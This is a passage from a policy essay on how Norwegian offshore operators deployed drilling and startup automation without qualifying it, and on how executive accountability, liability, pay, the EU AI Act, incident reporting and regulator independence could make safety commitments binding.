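| Complete a first use before installing the system widely | Equinor relied on a factory test in June 2019 and the existence of manuals |
| Evaluate the system on the first three mobile rigs in 2019 | Equinor did not do the evaluations |

Meanwhile, Equinor had required Novos in its contracts with the rig owners Odfjell and Transocean in 2018, Valaris in 2019 and Maersk in 2020. The 2018 contracts came before even the factory test. By the time of the audit, at least eight facilities were using the system. Such contracts make it harder for an operator to act on a bad test result, because it would have to renegotiate with several companies.

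The tests Equinor did carry out mainly showed whether the hardware and software worked together. Equinor had no criteria for whether a driller could work safely with the system, and the auditors found that doing so was often difficult. Drillers had to enter related settings in two systems that displayed the same information differently. The software sometimes gave error messages or took actions that the drillers could not explain, and some said they had lost their "feel" for the well. Other programs installed in Novos could not use its alarms, so if one of them detected a dangerous fault, someone onshore had to telephone the driller.

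Drillers switched to manual control when they doubted the system or when it was too slow to meet their performance targets. Few people on board knew that changing modes carried its own risks. KCA Deutag had listed a measure to deal with those risks but then cancelled it, along with an analysis of human factors. The human in the loop was the main protection if Novos failed, but neither company had tested whether that protection worked.

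KCA Deutag also had a written warning from the classification society DNV, which reviewed the design of Novos in 2019 and found faults in its screens. KCA Deutag registered the faults but soon closed the case because the supplier promised to fix them in future versions. KCA Deutag also cited an analysis by the supplier, which it had never seen. Later updates made little more than small changes to the graphics.

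Another study in 2019 was supposed to identify new hazards that Novos might create. Its most important recommendation was that the companies work closely together on roles, responsibilities and an "efficient phasing-in" of the system, which made the study partly a plan for installing the product.

The documents show the order of events more clearly than the motives. Equinor's managers may have believed that Novos was only an upgrade, and the auditors quote no one who decided to skip a test to save time. But that belief also shortened the work, and nobody outside the project seems to have questioned the belief.

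### Two orders, three and a half years apart

In June 2022 the regulator ordered Equinor to write criteria for developing, testing and using Novos, and to show through qualification that it met the safety requirements. Equinor had until 1 May 2023 to comply with the order, and until October 2022 to put temporary safeguards in place (Petroleum Safety Authority Norway, 2022).

The regulator held three meetings with Equinor in 2023 and asked it several times to clarify the criteria. The regulator then learned through other work that Equinor was putting Novos on more rigs. Equinor confirmed this at a meeting on 12 September 2025, more than two years after the deadline, according to Havtil (2025). It also said it had chosen to keep Novos at readiness level 4, "ready for first use", its level at the 2022 audit.

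On 19 December 2025 Havtil called the expansion a serious breach and issued a second order. Equinor must complete the demonstration by 1 June 2026, and before it uses Novos on any further facility. The order does not require Equinor to switch Novos off where it already runs. Equinor had three weeks to appeal to the Ministry of Energy.

It is not publicly known whether Equinor appealed, complied or missed the deadline. In early August 2026, two months after the deadline, the regulator's notice listed no outcome, and Equinor does not appear to have responded publicly. Offshore's *AI helping Equinor speed up seismic interpretation, well planning* (2026) covered both the order and Equinor's announcement of its AI savings, but included no comment from the company on the order.

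The low rating may reflect well on Equinor's engineers, who could have declared the system proven after several years of use. But the rating did not limit the roll-out, and Equinor kept installing Novos after labelling it "ready for first use". In a staged release, that label would have allowed Novos on only one rig, or a few, until the results justified more.

Managers may also have felt that operating experience had made the paperwork outdated. Crew on the Johan Sverdrup field later told auditors that Novos was useful, though complex and time-consuming to learn. Operating experience can count towards qualification if a company measures it against criteria, but Equinor was still discussing the criteria with the regulator.

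### How a product becomes "proven"

Vår Energi, another operator on the Norwegian shelf, decided it did not need to qualify Novos or DrillTronics. Its managers told auditors in December 2025 that the industry had used both since 2017. According to Havtil, they relied on the suppliers' assessments and on good reports from other companies, and made no assessment of their own.

A week after that audit ended, the regulator issued its second order to Equinor about the same product, Novos. The industry experience that reassured Vår Energi came partly from Equinor, which still rated Novos as ready for first use. If every operator treats the others' purchases as evidence that a system works, the system can gain a reputation as proven before anyone has finished testing it, and the supplier has little reason to correct that impression.

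Vår Energi's managers did see a need to qualify three other drilling systems, but they had no process for it and used the company's ordinary procedure for managing changes instead. They said they followed a recognised DNV standard for qualification, but the standard requires defined criteria and they could show only general goals. Their risk assessments of the new technology did not clearly address major accidents.

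The regulator had explained the difficulties of automated drilling to Vår Energi at a meeting in 2024. In 2025 the company recognised that it needed a qualification process, but it had not started work on one by the time of the audit. Ignorance of the problem therefore does not fully explain why the company waited. Setting up such a process costs money and delays projects, which may explain it, though the auditors do not give a reason.

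After auditors found three non-conformities, Havtil (2026) ordered Vår Energi in February 2026 to write criteria and qualify the technologies before using them, and to present a binding plan within two weeks. The auditors interviewed only three people, all in management, so the case provides good evidence of how the company made its decision but little evidence of how drillers coped with the result.

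### One Button Startup

Restarting an oil and gas plant takes many steps in the right order. Equinor installed a system called One Button Startup on Johan Sverdrup to run these steps automatically and save time. According to Havtil, the operators lost track of what the system was doing and chose not to use central parts of it. When a sequence stopped, they had to work out which one had stopped while dealing with everything else in the control room.

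Equinor had never evaluated the system. During the project, staff reported faults and suggested improvements in a spreadsheet. When the project ended, specialists on the platform took over responsibility and kept their own log, but nobody transferred the spreadsheet to it. This can happen when a company pays for automation as a project with an end date. Equinor was also designing new automated sequences for well barriers, but the people on Johan Sverdrup with experience of the old ones did not know about this work.

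The same control room had too many alarms. Equinor's own limit was four new alarms every ten minutes, but normal operation averaged about six. A single event, such as losing power from shore, could set off thousands. Equinor had granted itself an exemption in 2020 and extended it several times, although it noted in its application that operators had missed important alarms because there were so many. It had reduced the number of alarms in early 2024, so managers were not ignoring the problem. But repeatedly renewing an exemption after such warnings is close to what Vaughan calls the normalisation of deviance, and closer than anything investigators documented at Uber.

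Aker BP plans to use One Button Startup far more widely at its Yggdrasil development, where operators on land will normally control three offshore platforms. One platform will have no crew, another will normally have none, and Aker BP wants to leave the third empty for four weeks out of six after the first few years. Havtil's auditors visited in May 2026, before production had begun, and counted about 1,800 automated sequences, most of them for operating wells.

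Aker BP had not decided whether the sequences counted as new technology, and had no written criteria for qualifying them. Staff explained the main design rules to the auditors orally, such as that sequences should be short, easy to understand and able to return the plant to a safe state. The company tested individual sequences in a simulator, which helped it find faults early. It had not tested how operators would cope when several sequences ran at once.

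That omission matters because two operators will eventually run the whole area and handle its emergencies. A 2025 study identified high workload as a risk, even assuming that the digital tools still under development would work as intended. Aker BP had already built the control room and settled the staffing. Its 2024 analysis of how the room would cope in a crisis barely covered the new tools and recommended a further analysis. The company planned to do this after the platforms were operating, when changing the room or the staffing would be much harder.

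The auditors also found that Aker BP had not properly involved its safety delegates, the workers' elected representatives on health and safety. Some of them had joined the project, but only as users of the control room. Delegates are responsible for asking whether all the changes together make the work more dangerous, but none had taken part in assessing that. The delegates had also raised concerns about noise, but the company had not analysed it. The auditors could clearly hear conversations from neighbouring work areas in the control room.

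The findings came early enough for Aker BP to write criteria and test several sequences together before it depends on them. The company told the auditors that its process shutdown functions were independent of the ordinary control system. Havtil (2026) recorded four non-conformities, covering an emergency disconnect function, the qualification of sequences, the use of analysis in decisions and employee participation. The regulator asked the company to explain by 31 August 2026 how it would correct them.

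According to Offshore, auditors also found five non-conformities in March 2026 at the onshore room that remotely controls Equinor's Valemon field, and some of them raised doubts about the reliability of monitoring.

### AI projects seen from the regulator's side

The audits cover a few systems in detail. Lootz and colleagues take a wider view, drawing on the regulator's audits since 2018, its meetings with operators and suppliers, and research it commissioned. They describe projects for uses such as detecting corrosion in images, planning wells and predicting maintenance needs. Most of these systems advise people rather than control equipment.

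Companies said they feared being left behind, and also feared spending heavily on development and earning nothing because they deployed too late. The fear of wasted spending could be harder to resist, because it grows with every month of work and is strongest just before launch, when a failed test would be most useful.

Many of the people who build these tools are new to the offshore industry. Lootz and colleagues met developers and managers who did not know that the rules require tools to be qualified before use. They found no requirement for developers to be competent in risk assessment, and no plans to teach them about offshore work. The operators employ people with that knowledge, but those people seemed to have little contact with the developers. Projects often left out safety delegates and seldom included specialists in human factors. Users took part more often, but sometimes late,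 or mainly to discuss normal operations rather than what the tool should do in an emergency.

When asked about safety, many experts and managers said that a person would always be there to catch a mistake. They seemed unaware of the research on how poorly people monitor automation. Their risk assessments tended to consider one person using one system, whereas a driller's cabin contains several people and many systems. That simplification can mislead, as the Askepott shows with its two sets of screens and its telephone calls from shore.

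Operators still face these problems when they buy a tool. Suppliers sometimes changed a product without telling the operator, and sometimes the two had not agreed on who would maintain it. As a result, an operator could qualify one version of a model and unknowingly run another.

However, Lootz and colleagues also met AI developers who understood major accidents well and were keen to qualify their systems before deployment. Some developers and companies highly valued language models that answer questions from a company's own documents. Others strongly opposed using them in high-risk work, because an invented answer or a small change of wording could distort safety information. An operator's managers can therefore consult people inside the industry who will argue for caution. The paper does not report how common such developers are, or how many projects its other observations cover.

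### Why no reported incidents is weak reassurance

As of mid-2025, companies had reported no AI incidents to the regulator, and they had no criteria for deciding what to report. According to Lootz and colleagues, nobody had investigated an AI incident in the petroleum industry in Norway or abroad. A driller who switches to manual because the software behaves strangely may be seeing an early sign of a serious fault, but the event would probably not appear in any statistics.

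Norway's offshore industry has improved by studying events like this. Its indicators of major accident risk, such as leaks and loss of control over wells, improved solidly from 1991 to 2023. The same researchers credit part of this to companies investigating near misses and changing their equipment, procedures and training. Companies have not started doing this for AI.

A clean record would be weak evidence of safety in any case. Suppose eight rigs had each used Novos for six years without the software causing a serious accident. From those 48 rig-years, the operator could be 95% confident only that such accidents happen less than about once every 16 years on each rig, and no operator would accept a risk that high.

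### How far the audits can be generalised

The Norwegian audits largely avoid hindsight bias because no major accident involving the automation had led the auditors to look for a culprit. The auditors recorded missing tests and cancelled analyses while the systems were in use or still under construction. But without an accident, nobody can say how much the missing work increased the danger.

Breaking the rules also does not necessarily increase risk. Automated drilling may still be safer than manual drilling, and the regulator accepts that it can make operations more consistent and analyse information faster. None of the audits compared rigs with and without Novos. If the software prevents more mistakes than it causes, Equinor's roll-out may have reduced risk overall, but Equinor would have needed the missing evaluations to know.

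The regulator chooses what to audit according to risk, so its findings cannot show how common these failures are. All three operators had breached the rules on qualification. Even if auditors had picked the three at random, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that more than about 37% of operators breach these rules.

The conference paper does not independently confirm the audits either, because it uses them as evidence and one of its three authors, Linn Iren Vestly Bergh, was on the audit teams for both the Transocean Enabler and the Askepott. The audit reports include what managers told auditors but not the companies' replies to the findings, so the companies' side is mostly missing. The most reliable details are those a company could easily have disproved, such as contract dates and the lack of a written process.

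### The letter of May 2025

In May 2025 the regulator, Havtil, wrote directly to the companies about AI. It said its published advice did not always reach the right people and its auditors often met decision-makers who knew little about how the rules applied. The industry had repeatedly asked for guidance, so some of the failures may have come from confusion rather than haste.

The letter explained how existing rules apply to AI. An AI system that forms part of a barrier must be as reliable and independent as any other barrier. Tests must cover faults and accidents as well as normal operation. Companies must keep records of the data and testing behind a system and let inspectors see them. They must also maintain the model and its data throughout its life, train the people who use the system, and give employees' representatives a chance to take part when the system changes how people work.

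Vår Energi still had no qualification process seven months later, and Aker BP had no written criteria for its sequences after a year. Both had begun their projects before the letter arrived, and the auditors did not examine whether managers at either company had read it. But both companies had time to write down what their systems must achieve, among the cheapest steps in qualification, and neither had done so when the auditors came.

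## Rules and incentives that make commitment binding

Havtil's letter explained the rules, but managers could agree with all of it and still put off the work. Laws, pay schemes and reporting lines can penalize managers for delay or give someone else the power to stop a deployment. Of the measures below, only the European Union's AI Act was written specifically for AI, so most of the evidence comes from older hazards.

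### An executive who controls the money

Annex 19 to the Chicago Convention, a set of standards from the UN's International Civil Aviation Organization, calls for every airline to name an accountable executive, one person who answers for safety. National rules add detail. In the United States, the accountable executive must have final authority over the airline's operations, control the money and staff those operations need, and keep ultimate responsibility for safety.

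Executives above the Texas City site ordered its budget cuts. Aviation's rule would have closed this gap in accountability by requiring the accountable person to have the power to refuse the cuts. Applied to the relief-valve tool, the rule would make one executive answerable for both the decision to use it and the yearly cost of monitoring it.

An accountable executive may lack the power or knowledge the role requires. A parent company may control the budget of the executive's subsidiary, and a chief executive who answers for hundreds of software systems may sign for one without understanding it. There is also no good evidence that the role changes spending or accident rates. Regulators introduced it together with hazard reporting, risk assessment and internal audits. Large US airlines had to have all of these in place by 2018, when fatal crashes were already very rare, so comparing the years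 before and after shows almost nothing about the effect of the role itself.

### Directors in court

Section 37 of Britain's Health and Safety at Work Act makes directors and senior managers personally guilty of their company's offence if they consented to it, connived at it or caused it by neglect. They face an unlimited fine and up to two years in prison, and a court can ban them from running companies.

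A director can be neglectful by failing to ask about something that should have worried them, so they gain little by avoiding bad news. But in *R v Chargot* (2008), the House of Lords reasoned that a court can readily infer neglect when the danger arose from work under the director's control, and less readily the further the director was from that work. The owner of a 30-person chemical firm who tells the planner to accept whatever the valve tool recommends is therefore easier to convict than a board member five layers above the planner. The directors of large operators, which run many of the most dangerous sites, are the hardest to convict.

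Prosecutors can sometimes convict senior executives over safety violations. In 2015 an American jury convicted Don Blankenship, the former chief executive of the coal company Massey Energy, of conspiring to break mine safety rules before an explosion that killed 29 people. His unusually close monitoring of the mine's output helped the prosecution. He served a year in prison, the maximum for the offence.

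The closest good evidence on how managers respond concerns the threat of embarrassment before investors rather than prison. Since 2010, US law has required listed mining companies to include their safety records in their financial reports. *The Real Effects of Mandated Information on Social Responsibility in Financial Reports* (Christensen, Floyd and colleagues, 2017) compared these companies' mines with those of companies outside the rule. Injuries and safety citations fell at the listed companies' mines, although the same records had long been available elsewhere. Output per worker also fell, which suggests that the companies gave up some production for safety. The study covers everyday injuries at mines, but it gives some reason to think that an operator would take more care over AI if it had to publish which systems it had qualified.

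Personal liability can also encourage the defensive paperwork that Fingleton criticised in the nuclear industry. A director who fears prosecution may order another consultant's report on an AI tool instead of hiring the engineer the plant needs.

### Safety staff who can stop a deployment

In *Organising for Safety* (2019), Andrew Hopkins argues for changing an organisation's structure before trying to change its culture. He treats culture as the way an organisation does things, which depends on what it requires and rewards, and therefore on who reports to whom. If a site manager with an output target controls the safety engineer's pay and promotion, the engineer will learn to soften warnings. Hopkins would have such engineers report to a central safety department whose head reports to the chief executive. The new arrangement should then change their habits and eventually their beliefs.

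After the Deepwater Horizon explosion, BP created a central safety department and placed staff in each business with authority to intervene. The company reported 74 process safety events in its most serious category in 2011 and 20 in 2013. The reorganization can explain only part of this drop, because BP sold two large US refineries in 2013, including Texas City, and the disaster would have made its managers more careful even without the reorganization.

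Boeing, which builds aircraft but doesn't operate them, is a harder case for Hopkins. After two 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing made its engineers report to the chief engineer instead of to business managers, and set up a board safety committee. In February 2024, an expert panel convened by the US aviation regulator still found a disconnect between senior managers and other staff over safety culture, and found that employees who approve designs on the regulator's behalf could still face retaliation.

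Hopkins could reply that an arrangement that allows retaliation is structurally faulty. That reply is fair, but it makes the theory hard to disprove, because its supporters can blame any later failure on an incomplete reorganisation. Existing commitment may also lead to the structure, since a company that already cares about safety is more willing to give its safety staff a veto.

These objections weaken the theory more than the practical advice. An operator can avoid the lack of independent review seen at Uber by having someone outside the project approve each stage of an AI tool's release. This causes some delay, and the reviewers know the plant less well than the project team does.

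Each licence holder for a British nuclear site must have a nuclear safety committee to advise it. The company makes the final decision, but if it intends to reject the committee's advice, it must tell the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) and give its reasons. An operator in another industry could copy this for AI by reporting every overruled objection to its board.

### Pay

Many companies tie part of their executives' bonuses to safety, usually through the injury rate. In its report to shareholders, the drilling contractor Transocean called 2010 "the best year in safety performance in our Company's history", although its rig Deepwater Horizon had exploded that April, killing 11 people, nine of them Transocean employees. The bonus formula relied on the rate and potential severity of incidents across the fleet, so one catastrophe barely changed the result. The executives later gave their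 safety bonuses to a fund for the victims' families.

Injury bonuses also encourage people to hide injuries. Pransky, Snyder and colleagues (1999), in *Under-reporting of work-related disorders in the workplace*, studied industrial plants whose managers wanted to reach zero reported injuries. Fewer than 5% of workers had officially reported a work-related injury or illness in the past year, but 30% told the researchers that such a problem had kept them off work or limited the work they could do. Much of this was strain and pain, which are easier to hide than a burn, so the gap is probably smaller for accidents.

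Research on executive pay is more encouraging but less specific. Flammer, Hong and Minor (2019), in *Corporate governance and the rise of integrating corporate social responsibility criteria in executive compensation*, report that large US companies reduced their emissions and became more focused on the long term after adding social and environmental criteria, including safety, to executives' contracts. Executives seem to respond to what they are paid for, but this may not work as well for preventing major accidents, which can't be measured every year as emissions can.

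Paying managers for avoiding major accidents fails because the accidents are so rare that extra risk barely reduces a manager's expected pay. Suppose a plant manager loses a £50,000 bonus if there is a major accident, and the yearly chance of one is 1 in 1,000. Doubling that chance costs the manager £50 a year on average. A bonus can influence behaviour only if it depends on work that somebody can check each year.

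| Possible indicator for AI | What it would show | How a manager could improve it without improving safety |
|---|---|---|
| Share of AI systems qualified before use | Whether testing comes before deployment | Call a new system an upgrade, or write easy criteria |
| Share of planted errors that staff catch | Whether the human in the loop works | Plant obvious errors |
| Share of postponed valves in the check sample tested on time | Whether monitoring continues after launch | Choose valves that are probably healthy |
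| Safeguards still switched off after their restoration date | Whether temporary exceptions are becoming permanent | Extend the dates |

Someone who doesn't share in the bonus should measure the results. The figures also need to be broken down by how serious a failure would be. A company that qualified 36 of its 40 systems would score 90%, which would look good even if the other four all acted on safety barriers.

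The weight of each target also matters. Suppose a manager can earn a bonus of up to £100,000, half of it for controlling costs and a tenth for safety. If skipping a year-long trial raises the cost score from 60% to 90%, the manager gains £15,000, so even losing the entire safety portion leaves a net gain of £5,000. A company could instead pay no cost bonus unless every high-consequence system had passed qualification. This would remove the profit from skipping the trial, but it would also increase the reward for arguing that a system is low-consequence.

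### The EU's duties on companies that use AI

The AI Act places most of its duties on "providers", which develop AI systems or sell them under their own name. Article 26 covers "deployers", the companies that use "high-risk" systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, a deployer must:

- follow the provider's instructions and monitor how the system works
- give oversight to people with the competence, training, authority and support to do it
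- use relevant and representative input data, where it controls the data
- stop using the system and tell the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system presents a risk to health or safety
- report serious incidents immediately
- keep the system's logs for a suitable period of at least six months
- tell affected workers and their representatives before using the system at work

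The Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for a breach. For a large company, the limit is the higher of the two, which is a substantial sum even for an oil major.

The duty to give overseers authority addresses a real weakness, because a planner has little authority if the company ranks planners by how often they agree with the tool. But Article 26 does not require operators to measure how many errors their overseers catch, or to run a trial at their own plant. The six-month minimum for keeping logs is also too short for some hazards. If the valve tool wrongly postpones a test by a year, the company may discover the seized valve long after the log has been deleted. The words "appropriate to the intended purpose" should oblige the company to keep the log longer, but a manager looking for the cheapest option is likely to choose the six-month minimum.

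These duties do not yet apply. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026 for the group that includes critical infrastructure, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026.

| Where the AI works | Does Article 26 apply? | Date |
|---|---|---|
| As a safety component in managing road traffic or supplying electricity, gas, heating or water | Yes | 2 December 2027 |
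| As a safety component of certain products that need outside certification, such as some lifts and pressure equipment | Yes | 2 August 2028 |
| As a safety component of machinery, aircraft, trains or cars | No, separate rules for each sector apply | New AI requirements for machinery are due by 2 August 2028 |
| Elsewhere in a chemical works, outside all these groups | No | None |

Whether the AI Act covers a system depends more on product law and public services than on how dangerous the site is. An AI system that protects a power station can be high-risk, while a similar system at a chemical works may fall outside the Act, although ordinary safety law still covers it. Machinery was under the Act's main regime until the 2026 amendment. The Commission must now write equivalent requirements into the machinery rules, but the provisions it has to carry over concern the system's design and its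 manufacturer, and do not include Article 26.

Even at a power station, how the EU AI Act applies to an AI system depends largely on whether the system is a "safety component". Recital 55, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that "directly protect" the infrastructure, or people and property. The European Commission's example is an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. A tool that schedules valve tests protects people less directly, so it is less clearly a safety component.

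The 2026 amendment excludes AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance, and its preamble leaves the provider to determine what a system is intended to do. A supplier could therefore sell the valve tool as maintenance optimisation. But the amendment also includes any AI system whose failure would endanger health and safety, however it is labelled. A seized relief valve endangers both, so an operator would be unwise to rely on the supplier's description. According to the law firm McCann FitzGerald's briefing *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* (2026), the Commission consulted on draft guidelines for critical infrastructure until 23 June 2026.

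The transitional rules encourage companies to sell and buy systems before the new requirements apply. If a supplier lawfully sells or installs one unit of a system before the relevant date, it can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A power company that buys an AI safety system in November 2027 could avoid duties that would apply to a new design a month later. The exemption also gives the supplier and the power company a reason to avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the system safer. Lawmakers commonly exempt existing products because companies cannot easily redesign what they have already sold, but here the exemption could leave the oldest systems with the fewest obligations.

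The amendment also softened the duty on staff training. Companies previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff had enough knowledge of AI. They must now take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, but need not guarantee any particular level. Article 26's stricter requirement for competent overseers will matter more for operators once it applies.

### Reporting AI incidents

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood their clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA.

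The US aviation regulator set up a confidential reporting scheme, but pilots worried that an agency with the power to suspend their licences would read their reports. In 1976 the regulator therefore handed the scheme to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. NASA removes names before sharing a report. The regulator generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents. The scheme has since received more than two million reports. Britain has run a similar one, CHIRP, since 1982.

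These schemes can't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report. Nobody has cleanly separated their effect on accidents from the effects of better aircraft and training. They are good at finding problems that one company would rarely see, which makes them well suited to AI, because many sites may run the same model. If a flaw appears once in 50 years at a given plant, and 40 plants use the system, the industry will see it about every 15 months.

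An AI report would have to contain details that ordinary accident forms leave out.

| What to record | Example from the relief-valve tool |
|---|---|
| Supplier, version and date of last retraining | Version 4.2, retrained in March |
| What the AI could do alone | It recommended changes, and a planner approved them |
| What went in and what came out | Normal sensor readings, and a recommendation to postpone the test by a year |
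| What the person saw, and how long they had | One of 60 recommendations that morning, with no reason given |
| How the error came to light | A random check found the valve seized |
| What could have happened | A vessel could have burst because the valve would not open |
| Who else is exposed | Twelve other sites use the same version |

The line about the planner's 60 recommendations may be the most useful. Without it, a reader would probably blame the planner for carelessness, and the company would arrange more training when it needed to cut the workload.

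Somebody also has to decide what counts as an incident. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident requires harm, such as a death, serious damage to property or the environment, or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The seized valve would not qualify, because no harm resulted. A better threshold for learning would include any case in which another safeguard had to catch the AI's error, or in which staff switched the AI off because they no longer trusted it. That would cover the Norwegian drillers who changed to manual control at a time when companies had reported no AI incidents.

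A low reporting threshold brings in many trivial reports, and someone has to pay staff to read them. It also conflicts with personal liability, since directors who could face prosecution will be reluctant to describe their company's mistakes. Aviation compromises by protecting reports of errors that ended harmlessly and leaving accidents to investigators and the courts. Suppliers' contracts can also stop operators from sharing a tool's faults, and operators could refuse to buy on those terms.

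### What regulators can enforce

Inspections make workplaces safer. *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in high-hazard industries that California's safety regulator had randomly selected and inspected with 409 similar ones that it had not inspected. The inspected workplaces had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. Because the regulator chose workplaces at random, this is stronger evidence than any available on accountable executives or directors' liability. However, the study covers everyday injuries, and an inspector can spot a missing machine guard more easily than an AI model that has drifted.

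Inspecting AI takes people who understand both the model and the plant. Verma and Williams (2025), in *Towards an AI Observatory for the Nuclear Sector*, note that nobody has properly documented who in the nuclear industry has both skills. They want independent regulators to develop their own experts wherever the companies have more. Otherwise an inspector may have to rely on the operator's explanation of the system, much as an operator may rely on the supplier's. They also wrote that regulators had taken few concrete steps on AI, which is less true now that ONR has published its ALARP guide and NCC Group's research.

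In ONR's latest annual report on the nuclear industry, published on 8 October 2026, chief inspector Mike Finnerty concluded that sites were operating safely and securely. But his confidence was "more limited" where improvements in leadership, governance, resilience and specialist skills had "not yet been sufficiently embedded", according to *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (2026), a New Civil Engineer article reposted by nuclear-news. This reservation applied only to some companies.

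The cyber security findings are the most relevant to AI, because both involve digital risks that need scarce specialists and the board's attention. Inspectors found that companies were improving but remained below the expected standard, particularly in governance, resources, culture and leadership. A company that lacks the people and money for cyber security may well struggle to find them for AI assurance, though the inspectors did not test this.

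Nuclear companies also reported some incidents late and applied different thresholds for what to report. If they have this trouble with rules they have known for decades, a new reporting category for AI will need a very clear definition. Accident and incident rates at nuclear sites were above their long-term average. A year earlier, ONR's *Satisfactory performance in UK nuclear industry, reports regulator* (2025) had recorded a 16% rise in incidents but a slight fall in significant events. Most of the recent events at the Hartlepool power station, which ONR moved to its highest level of attention for safety, concerned workers' health and safety rather than the reactors.

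Five weeks after the report, Finnerty signed a letter to the chancellor on behalf of a new forum of nuclear chief executives, calling current regulation and delivery "too slow and fragmented" and asking for urgent reform that would maintain safety. *Former nuclear chief inspector ‘uncomfortable’ with letter sent to chancellor from regulator* (Pashby, 2026) lists 12 organisations in the forum, including Sellafield Ltd, which Finnerty's report had criticised for industrial safety shortfalls.

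The letter was a response to political pressure. In March 2026, after the Nuclear Regulatory Review, the previous chancellor, Rachel Reeves, had told regulators and companies that delay "carries its own risks" and asked them to address excessive risk aversion, according to ONR's *UK nuclear industry leaders unite in response to Chancellor’s call for sector-wide* (2026). In its corporate plan for 2026/27, ONR promised to be "less risk-averse and more open to innovation". By September it had told ministers how it would speed up licensing, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026).

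Sam Harbison, a former chief nuclear inspector, told New Civil Engineer that the joint letter weakened the separation between promoting nuclear power and regulating it. He did not believe a regulator could share a purpose with the industry it regulates. Finnerty believes the forum lets regulators and companies learn from each other and hold each other to account for the pace of change while keeping the industry safe. Regulators do have to talk to companies, and an inspector who understands why a good AI tool is delayed can help bring it into use. But ONR could have done this by replying to the chancellor separately, as it had already done once.

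The government also moved responsibility for sponsoring ONR from its work and pensions department to its energy department in 2026. A year earlier, ONR's chair, Nicola Crauford, had told a parliamentary committee that, as she understood it, the old arrangement protected ONR's independence, because the energy department has nuclear activities and could influence the regulator. Pashby reports that ministers respond that ONR's legal powers are unchanged and that they do not intervene in its regulatory decisions.

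None of this shows that ONR has lowered its standards. In the same year it put Hartlepool under closer supervision, and there is no published case of ONR accepting weak evidence about an AI system to please ministers. But outsiders would struggle to spot one, because an inspector who decides not to ask for another six months of testing may leave no public record. Ministers' formal directions to ONR, by contrast, must by law go before Parliament once a year.
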